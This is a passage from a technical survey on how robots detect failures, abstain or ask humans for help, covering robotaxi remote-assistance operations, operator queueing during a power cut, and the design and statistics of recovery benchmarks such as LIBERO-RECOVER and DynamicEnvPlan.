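Uncertainty scores can also fail completely. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that generate several candidate actions and execute the one that a scoring model rates best. If every candidate is unsafe, such a robot executes the least bad one. BOKBO adds the option of executing none, at which point a person could take over.

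Two signals seem to show when to do this, and both are free because the robot has already generated the candidates. The policy may have little confidence in the chosen action, or the candidates may disagree with each other. Singh and colleagues generated each candidate by adding random noise to the policy's action a₀:

aₖ = a₀ + σξₖ

Here ξₖ is random noise and σ sets its size. The difference between two candidates is σ(ξⱼ − ξₖ), because a₀ cancels out. The camera image and the instruction affect only a₀, so the disagreement between candidates contains no information about either. Raising σ from 0.02 to 0.20 makes the disagreement ten times as large, whether the arm is about to put the ball down gently or ram the drawer.

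The experiments confirmed this. Disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with σ but only −0.01 with unsafe actions, where 1 means that two quantities always rise together and 0 means no relation. Confidence did hardly better, at 0.98 and −0.05. When the candidates came from the policy's own randomness instead of added noise, the correlations with unsafe actions grew to about 0.2 in magnitude, making the signals somewhat useful. FIPER's entropy score is also computed from the policy's own samples, which may be why it could detect failures.

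Singh and colleagues then trained a small network to predict unsafe actions from the camera images, the robot's state, the proposed action and the task. Without the option to abstain, 8.6% of executed actions were unsafe. When BOKBO declined to act on the riskiest 20% of decisions, that share fell to 3.1%, and task success rose slightly from 68% to 71%. A threshold tuned on separate data, with no formal guarantee, did nearly as well (3.4% unsafe actions and 69% task success). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the predictor.

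BOKBO's formal guarantee is also weaker than Singh and colleagues claim. The calibration formula limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe, but they state the 5% limit for executed actions alone. If 5% of all decisions are both executed and unsafe, and the robot executes 80% of its decisions, then 6.25% (5/80) of executed actions are unsafe. In their tests, at most 5% of executed actions were unsafe on 86% of random splits of the data.

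"Unsafe" here almost always means that the arm used too much force. A single limit of 50 newtons would have classed 92% of expert demonstrations with a pack of butter as unsafe, so the researchers set each task's limit slightly above the forces in its demonstrations. The limit for butter is 260 newtons, about the weight of 26 kilograms. That much force may be normal in the simulated task, but it would be dangerous if the arm were pressing on someone's hand.

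### Setting the threshold by finished tasks

Engineers usually care about the accuracy of a robot's requests for help only because it affects whether the robot finishes its task. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the threshold for asking based on the outcomes of whole tasks. Their system, R2-VLA, gives the policy a few relevant demonstrations at each step. A predictor estimates how far the policy's next action will be from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds the threshold.

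To set the threshold, they run the robot on a set of calibration tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. Every candidate needs its own runs, because help at one step changes all the states that follow. A lower threshold may even lead to fewer requests overall, if asking early prevents the arm from having problems later.

Suppose an engineer wants at most 20% of tasks to fail, tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each and accepts a 10% chance of approving any threshold that is too lax. Dividing that chance equally allows 1% for each threshold. If the true failure rate were 20%, 100 tasks would include ten or fewer failures 0.6% of the time and eleven or fewer 1.3% of the time, so a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most ten times. The engineer then picks the passing threshold with the fewest requests for help. Certifying 80% success therefore takes 1,000 runs and requires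 the robot to succeed at least 90% of the time in calibration.

Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA on four LIBERO suites with three policies and met the target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations. The twelfth missed by about one percentage point. They also compared rules for asking, using π0-FAST:

| Rule for asking | Average success | Decisions made by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62.8% | 0% |
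| Ask at random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Ask when action entropy is high | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Ask when R2-VLA's predictor exceeds its threshold | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Timing the requests well clearly helps, since random requests at the same rate achieved much less. But the expert in these tests was another trained policy, which could supply an action at every request. A person who supplied half of the arm's actions would practically be operating it. Requests were less frequent with the other two policies, at 21% and 33% of decisions, but still far too frequent for one person to supervise several robots.

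The certificate also depends on how often the human helper succeeds. If the expert who helps during calibration succeeds more often than a tired operator does at work, the robot will fail more often than the engineer expects. The engineer also has to recalibrate when the policy's stored demonstrations change. Liu and colleagues do this with new tasks after each update.

### How robotaxis ask for help

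Robotaxis are the best-documented case of machines that regularly send requests for help to people. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo's assistants work from a common pool rather than watching particular cars, according to the company's letter to Markey. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, which the system passes to a free assistant with the right training. The assistant may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average. The car keeps control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

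The car can also reject advice or delay acting on it. In one of the company's examples, an assistant proposed a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that path. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The team's tool moves the car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a fast lane. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

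Waymo did not tell Markey how often its cars ask for help, arguing that the raw number isn't material to how well they drive. But its other figures put an upper limit on the average time assistants spend helping per ride. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so assistants worked less than 1.8 minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

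The kinds of request change as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These are percentages, so they don't show how much the total number of interactions changed, but they suggest that an operator's training and screen layout can become outdated within a few years.

### When the person is wrong

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant about it. The assistant wrongly cleared the car to proceed, and it passed the stopped bus, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board.

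The car was right to stop and ask, but its ability to reject unsafe advice was of little use because it had asked about the very fact it needed to judge that advice. KnowNo has the same weakness, since its guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. In the kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials, so if 5% of the answers had been wrong, they could have caused up to 3.4% of all trials to fail.

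A robot can reduce this risk by combining the person's answer with its own evidence. Suppose a car estimates a 90% chance that a bus's stop signals are on, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. If the assistant answers "no", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

The car should keep waiting. A second "no" from an assistant who hadn't seen the first answer would reduce the chance to about 2%. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while passing one that is letting children off could kill a child, so the car should need much stronger evidence to pass than to wait.

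How the robot presents the question also matters. A flashing light can be dark in any single image, so the assistant needs a few seconds of video. The screen should also show why the car stopped, because an assistant who sees only "May I proceed?" and an empty road may not look for a bus at the edge of the picture.

### When many robots ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said in a statement afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm this first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the slow answers left cars standing in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service in the area. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they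 could cross dark signals more decisively.

The queue formed although each car was asking a simple question. The average number of busy operators is

fleet size × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60

Suppose 3,000 cars each make one request an hour and an operator takes half a minute to answer each one. (These rates are invented, as Waymo hasn't published its own.) On average, 25 operators are busy. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of that number is about √25, or five. A staff of 70 is then nine standard deviations above the average and looks far larger than necessary.

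Now suppose the power fails in a city with 600 of the cars. Each of these cars reaches a dark signal after three minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. The other 2,400 cars still need 20 operators, which leaves 50 for the city, and they can answer 100 requests a minute. With no waiting, each car would take 3.5 minutes per signal and the 600 cars would send 171 requests a minute. The queue grows until the delay slows the cars down enough to match the operators:

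600 / (3 + 0.5 + wait) = 100

The wait is 2.5 minutes at every signal. If the unfamiliar scenes also make each answer take a minute, the operators can handle only 50 requests a minute and the wait rises to eight minutes. A three-hour power cut is less than 2% of a week, so an engineer who planned staffing from weekly averages would barely notice it.

Robot arms could have the same problem. A faulty software update might make every arm in a warehouse request help with drawers it used to open without trouble, or a lighting failure might trigger all their monitors at once. The event that causes the requests may also damage the connection the robots use to send them.

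More operators would shorten the queue, but reducing the number of requests costs less. Engineers can decide in advance what the robot should do in a known kind of emergency, as Waymo planned to do for power cuts. The system can also group similar requests. An operator who confirmed once that the lights were out across a district could answer requests from hundreds of cars in half a minute, though a mistake would affect all of them. If a queue still forms, operators should handle the most dangerous cases first, such as a car that is blocking a fire engine.

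### When nobody answers

A robot must be able to stay safe when no operator answers. Aurora explicitly requires this of its trucks. If no specialist responds to a request, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one if the connection fails, and the company can send staff to a car that nobody can help remotely.

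For a robot arm, the safe response depends on what it asked:

- If it asked about the goal, it should put the ball down somewhere safe and leave the task unfinished.
- If it asked for confirmation, it can try a different plan that doesn't depend on the uncertain fact, or stop.
- If it asked for approval of a risk, it should treat silence as a refusal.
- If it asked someone to take control, it should stay still and alert a person nearby.

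The robot should reach a safe state before it asks a person for help, just as it should before calling a planner. But a stopped robot can cause trouble for others, as the stationary cars in San Francisco did. A robot arm in a shared kitchen should therefore wait where it doesn't block the sink or the way out.

Requests also need a time limit because a late answer may no longer fit the scene. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. Suppose the robot asks whether it may open the drawer, and the user answers "yes" two minutes later, when a child's hand is resting on the front. The robot has to check the scene again before it acts, just as it must with a new plan. If someone has already opened the drawer, the robot should withdraw the question so that nobody spends time on it.

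If nobody replies within the time limit, the robot shouldn't send the same request again, since this would lengthen the queue that may have caused the delay. It can instead leave a message that the ball is on the table because the drawer was closed and nobody replied, and the user can decide later what to do.

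## Testing recovery and routing before deployment

Most robot benchmarks report *task success*, the share of runs that end with the goal met. A robot that finds the drawer shut, gets no reply to its question and leaves the ball on the table has done the right thing, but its run would count as a failure. If the robot instead reopened a drawer that the user had shut to keep the ball out, the run would count as a success. Kim and colleagues point out that unsafe behaviour can persist in runs counted as successful.

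Task success also depends on how often trouble occurs during the test. Suppose something goes wrong in 5% of runs, and a robot succeeds in 20% of those and 98% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 94.1%. If engineers raise its success in the troubled runs to 80%, the overall rate rises only to 97.1%, and they could easily miss that difference in a test of a hundred runs.

A success rate alone doesn't show how often robots fail and recover during a run. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots directly, analyzes runs from 12 benchmarks. On average, 54.9% of successful runs contained at least one failed action, so the robot either recovered from the failure or succeeded without needing to. The agents recovered from 37.7% of failed actions within ten further actions and from 63.7% by the end of the run.

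### Staging a disturbance

To measure recovery, testers have to cause the trouble themselves, at a moment they know. A trial could go as follows:

1. Choose a disturbance and the event that triggers it, such as the gripper coming within ten centimetres of the drawer with the ball.
2. Write down the right route before the run.
3. Run the trial with the recovery system on, and again from the same starting state with it off.
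4. Check that the disturbance had its intended physical effect.
5. Score detection, routing and recovery separately.

When robots work at different speeds, it is better to trigger the disturbance on an event, such as picking up the ball, than at a fixed time, because a slow robot may not have picked up the ball by 8 seconds. The disturbance should be identical for every system. The injected-failure test in *Back to the Familiar Future* uses the same task, starting state, injection time, and type and size of disturbance for all methods.

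A system may try local recovery before it escalates, so the record of the right route should name the handler that must end up with the problem, the responses allowed before that and a time limit. For example, if the arm has bumped the drawer shut, one homing attempt followed by a new plan may be acceptable, but five attempts would not be. Testers should write this record before the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to call whatever the robot did reasonable.

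The run without the recovery system shows whether the disturbance mattered. *DiMuRe* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called LIBERO-Disturb, warns that specifying a disturbance doesn't guarantee that it will happen, have the intended effect or stop the robot from finishing. For example, a command to shut the drawer might leave it half open, and the policy could still get the ball in. Testers can read the drawer's position from a sensor, and they should discard a trial only if that reading shows the disturbance didn't happen as specified, not because of how the robot responded.

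Paired runs also show whether the recovery system causes failures. Suppose that in 50 pairs, it rescues 12 runs that fail without it and causes three to fail that succeed without it. Only these 15 pairs distinguish the two versions. If the system made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. Testers also need pairs without any disturbance, because a false alarm could make those runs fail.

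### A test matrix for the drawer

For the instruction to put the blue ball into the open drawer, a small matrix could look like this:

| Group | Disturbance | Right route | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | The table has a new cloth | Continue | The robot stops or asks for help |
| Harmless change | The drawer slides shut after the ball is inside | Finish | The robot reopens the drawer |
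| State drift | The gripper is two centimetres off before the grasp | Local recovery | The robot calls the planner |
| State drift | The ball drops onto the table, within reach | Local recovery | The arm continues with an empty gripper |
| Invalidating change | The arm bumps the drawer shut while holding the ball | Planner | The arm homes repeatedly |
| Invalidating change | A person pushes the drawer shut | Person | The robot reopens it without asking |
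| Invalidating change | The ball rolls off the table, out of reach | Person | The robot keeps searching the table |
| Combination | The cloth is new and the ball drops | Local recovery | The robot treats the cloth as the problem |
| Combination | The arm bumps the drawer shut and the ball drops | Planner | The robot regrasps the ball and pushes it against the drawer |
| Combination | A person shuts the drawer and the ball drops | Person | The robot restarts the whole task |
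| Hazard | A dummy hand enters the drawer as the arm descends | Stop | The arm continues because the scene looks familiar |

The drawer closes in five of these rows, but only two of them require a planner. A router that had learned to replan whenever the drawer was closed would get the other three wrong.

The way testers stage a disturbance can change which response is correct. When a person moves the ball by hand, as in the trial by Zhou and colleagues, a router might respond to the hand instead of the ball's new position. To test an ordinary slip, testers could open the gripper with a hidden command.

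### Measuring each stage

Eight measures cover the stages between the disturbance and the end of the run:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the disturbance taking effect to the alarm | Leaving out disturbances that never triggered an alarm |
| False alarms per hour | Alarms in normal and harmlessly changed scenes, divided by hours of operation | Testing only unchanged scenes |
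| Escalating too little | Share of cases needing a planner or person that stayed at a lower level | Combining this with the opposite error |
| Escalating too much | Share of cases that went to a higher level than necessary | Leaving out harmless changes |
| Recovery rate | Share of disturbed runs that reach the outcome recorded in advance | Counting a goal the user no longer wanted |
| Time to recover | Time from the disturbance to renewed progress | Averaging only the runs that recovered |
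| New damage | Breakages, spills and excessive force after the disturbance, compared with the paired run | Checking only the ball |
| Human minutes | Time people spend reading, answering, steering and repairing | Counting every request as equally long |

The two routing errors need separate rates because a useless router can still have high overall accuracy. If local recovery is the right response to 90 of 100 alarms, a router that always chooses it is 90% accurate but misroutes the other ten.

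Engineers can also use separate scores for each stage to decide what to fix first. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of disturbances, the router sends 80% of those to the right handler, and that handler succeeds 70% of the time, while the wrong handler never succeeds. The robot then recovers in about 50% of runs. Testers can repeat the trials and give the robot the right route after each alarm. Recovery would rise to 63%, whereas perfect detection with the old router would raise it to only 56%, so engineers would gain more by starting with the router.

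A robot also needs a reliable way to tell whether a recovery worked. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a VLM for this job on 90 moments from runs on three kinds of robot, split equally between moments after success, midway through the task and after a failure. The VLM was right 93.3% of the time on average, but some of its errors were false reports of success, which can end a retry that the robot needs. If testers used the same VLM to score the trials, these false reports would also raise the robot's score. Testers should use the simulator's own state or human judges instead, although people sometimes disagree. In *AgentRoboCritic*, a second reading of 24 failures agreed with the first in 21 cases on whether the robot had recovered.

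The average time people spend helping a robot can depend heavily on a few incidents. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) records this time separately and stops the robot's clock while a person helps. People spent 10.4 seconds per success when the robot was limited to two retries, and 2.3 seconds under a rule based on whether the task was still feasible. However, the 10.4-second figure comes from about 21 successes, and a single 130-second repair accounts for roughly 60% of the time. Testers should therefore report the individual times as well as the average.

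A test run can continue after a person helps the robot. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a study of robots on pavements and campus paths, an operator guides the robot back to a safe position and returns control to it. Every method therefore covers the full route, and a robot can't avoid the difficult parts by asking for help early. But because every run is completed, the completion rate is meaningless without the number of takeovers.

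### Starting from a policy's own failures

Artificial disturbances may not resemble the failures that policies cause on their own. *LIBERO-RECOVER* therefore collects failures from several policies run on 130 LIBERO tasks. A VLM identified when each run went wrong and graded the failure, and four people with experience operating robots reviewed the grades. The benchmark contains 2,178 of these failure scenarios.

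Each test starts from the saved state with the original instruction, and the policy has 520 control steps, or 26 seconds, to finish the task. There are ten runs per scenario, five with the gripper open at the start and five with it closed. Loose objects shift by up to two centimetres between runs. The four levels of difficulty depend on what the robot must do before it can finish. The success rates below are averages over four task suites, each with equal weight:

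| Level and recovery needed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.5 | Wan2-Policy | Cosmos-Predict2-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the action | 48% | 47% | 40% | 30% | 18% | 15% |
| 2. Adapt the action to a changed object | 26% | 24% | 23% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| 3. Restore the object's state first | 14% | 14% | 16% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| 4. Clear or restore something else first | 5% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

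OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks but only 23.0% of the recovery tasks. (The paper's text gives 20.8%, which doesn't match the average of its four suite results.) The ranking of the policies is also less certain than it looks in the table, because OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have identical non-zero scores in six of the 16 combinations of suite and level, so one set of results may contain a copying error.

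These rates show how much harder recovery becomes when the robot has to do something other than the original task. In one example, a bowl blocked the way to a wine bottle. The policy kept reaching for the bottle and pushed into the bowl instead of moving it aside. The rates don't estimate how often a robot would recover from an ordinary mishap, because each state comes from a run in which a policy had already failed.

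The developers also trained two policies on 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery. GR00T's recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its success on standard LIBERO rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose from 23.0% to 25.4%, while its standard success fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. Evidently, a policy can get better at recovering when it starts from a failed state without getting much better at recovering from failures during its own runs.

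The benchmark's *recovery consistency* score can be high even when a policy rarely recovers, because it is one minus the standard deviation of the recovery rates for different tasks. A policy that failed every time would get a perfect score of 1. Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy scored highest, at 0.87 and 0.88, although they had the lowest recovery rates at the first two levels.

LIBERO-RECOVER tests local recovery but not detection or routing. Each run begins after the failure, so no monitor has to detect it. The instruction also remains valid in every scenario, so a robot that always retried would never be penalized for failing to ask a person.

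### Changing the scene between decisions

DynamicEnvPlan comes closer to the closed-drawer case, because the scene changes during the task. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it in a household simulator for *From Failures to Supervision*. A planner chooses one command at a time, such as "grasp", "open" or "turn off", and the simulator carries it out. A second model opens or shuts a container, switches an appliance on or off, or makes a command fail. Navigation drift, moved objects and undone placements are also available but aren't part of the default test. The target is two disturbances per run.

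Yuan and colleagues trained a small planner, DynaPlanner, on successful recoveries and compared it with larger models on 21 test tasks:

| Planner | Tasks completed | Recovery score | Repeated invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaPlanner | 76% | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| DynaPlanner's base model, without this training | 33% | 0.17 | 0.29 |

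An invalid step counts as recovered if the planner takes a working action soon afterward and the run eventually succeeds. The recovery score is the share of invalid steps that are recovered. DynaPlanner and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same share of tasks, but DynaPlanner's recovery score was almost twice as high.

DynaPlanner recovered from 26 of 35 disturbances (74%), 24 of them at its next decision and the other two within two decisions. The average recovery time of 1.08 decisions excludes the nine disturbances from which it never recovered, so this average has to be reported with the recovery rate.

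All the injected disturbances are relevant to the task and recoverable by design, so the test can't show whether a planner would ignore a harmless change or give up on a hopeless task. The planner also handles every problem itself, because its commands don't include asking a person. Since containers open and close between decisions, the test doesn't measure whether a moving arm would stop in time.

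### Trying different corrections from the same state

A failed run doesn't show whether the robot made a bad decision or failed to carry out a good one. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to find out. A language model called the coach picks the decision that probably caused the failure and proposes another action. The simulator returns to the earlier state, tries that action and lets the robot's policy continue. If the robot then completes the current stage of the task, the correction can become training data. Injected faults stay the same in each attempt, so a correction can't pass just because a random grasp failure has disappeared.

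Only 55% of the coach's 3,114 proposals passed this check. When Bernat and colleagues trained a policy on the proposals without checking them, it recovered in 5.00% of a separate set of tests with injected faults. With checking, the recovery rate was 26.25%. Proposed corrections therefore need to be tested, even when the explanation of the failure is plausible.

Bernat and colleagues also trained a policy on more alternative actions and tested it on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 of 30 for a policy trained on a stronger model's successful runs. They rightly present this as evidence that the method can transfer to a real robot, not that it works better there.

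Testers could also use this technique to choose the right route, although the paper doesn't do this. They could save the simulator's state at the alarm, then try local recovery and replanning ten times each from that state. If local recovery worked eight times and replanning nine, local recovery would usually be the better first choice because it is faster. If local recovery never worked, the problem should go to the planner. But a simulator that checks only for "ball in drawer" would also count a run as successful if the robot reopened a drawer that the user had shut on purpose. For such cases, testers still have to write down what the user wants.

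LIBERO-RECOVER, DynamicEnvPlan and MAGMA-GEN don't show whether an alarm would reach the right handler. *DiMuRe* comes closer, because its system chooses between reusing the existing program, applying a recovery skill and replanning. LIBERO-Disturb also keeps the disturbances and scoring separate from the system under test. *DiMuRe*'s three options don't include asking a person, but *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) cites several benchmarks that test whether an agent asks for help or abstains, including HiL-Bench and *The Yes-Man Syndrome*. Other tests, such as LIBERO-Anomaly-10, cover detection. A team testing the drawer robot would have to combine these tests in one trial.

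### How many trials are enough

A perfect record from a few trials is weak evidence. If a robot succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, it succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the lowest success rate that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials, p is 0.74. Ten successes out of ten, as in the plan-repair test by Yuan and Holladay, therefore support only a success rate above 74%. Solving for n instead gives the number of trials needed to show a particular rate:

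| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Before they start, testers must choose how many failures to allow. If they plan 59 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure and continue to 93, they have given the robot two chances to pass. Good robots also often fail the zero-failure test. One with a true success rate of 99% would pass all 59 trials only 55% of the time.

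Published lower bounds are often slightly below those from the one-sided formula because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower bound of 83.2%, whereas the one-sided formula gives 86.1%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that runs from 72% to 100% for 10 successes in 10 trials.

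Mixed results leave even more uncertainty. With ten trials and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026). *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 runs per task for comparing policies on individual tasks. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), yet there is an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

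The numbers also apply to each row of the test matrix separately, so showing 95% success in all 11 rows would take at least 649 trials. A total of 59 successes spread over the matrix supports a claim only about that mixture of cases, and the robot might still fail half the time when a person shuts the drawer. If testers can't run enough trials for every row, they should concentrate on the rows where a mistake would do the most harm.

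Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two recovery routines. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a case where testers needed 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish a difference, but only 18 when they scored how far the robot got. Graded scores help less with routing, because a robot shouldn't get partial credit for nearly opening the wrong drawer.

If a monitor runs for H hours without a false alarm, and false alarms occur independently, its false alarm rate is below about 3/H per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that it raises fewer than one false alarm per eight-hour day therefore takes about 24 hours of testing without a false alarm.

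Trials are rarely fully independent. *Physical AI* notes that they may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. A common correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials per setup and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same setup. Suppose testers run ten trials in each of six kitchens, and ρ is 0.2. The 60 trials are then worth about 21 independent ones, and a perfect record supports a success rate of only about 87%. More kitchens would help more than more trials in the same six.

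### Simulation, recordings and real arms

Simulation can supply most of the trials. Testers can run thousands of them, start every method from the same state and let the arm fail without breaking real glasses. But friction, sensor noise and control errors may differ on a real arm. *LIBERO-RECOVER* acknowledges this limitation in its results.

Recordings from real robots contain real noise, and testers can easily run a new monitor on them. They are well suited to measuring detection delay and false alarms, and can show which handler the router would choose first. They can't test the recovery itself, because the ball in the recording won't move differently when the new system chooses a different action. Engineers can collect more hours of data by running the new monitor on a working robot, where it records alarms but doesn't stop the arm.

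Trials on a real arm are necessary to test contact, response times and people's reactions, but they are slow. At five minutes per trial, including resetting the scene, a single row takes about five hours with 59 trials and about 25 hours with 299. It therefore makes sense to find likely problems in simulation first and use the arm for the cases where the simulator is least reliable, such as a ball jammed against the drawer. Tests with a hand in the drawer should use a dummy.

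Developers who stage their own disturbances can easily make their system look better than it is. They know which events it handles, and they may choose clear, single disturbances at convenient moments. The test failures may also resemble the training failures too closely. In *Back to the Familiar Future*, the same procedure generated both, though the individual episodes differed. The CARE experiments showed how much this resemblance can matter, since training on errors similar to the policy's own improved its results. *Recova* uses different random seeds and object layouts for its development and test runs. This prevents the system from memorising a scene, but doesn't show how it would respond to a new kind of failure.

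In a fairer test, someone outside the team would choose the disturbances, including some kinds that the developers have never seen. For the drawer robot, the outsider might choose a drawer that sticks halfway, or a second blue ball that appears after the first has fallen. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends that testers write the success criteria before the run and that someone else score it. It also recommends matching the starting scenes by overlaying camera images, and alternating between systems in one session without revealing which one is running.
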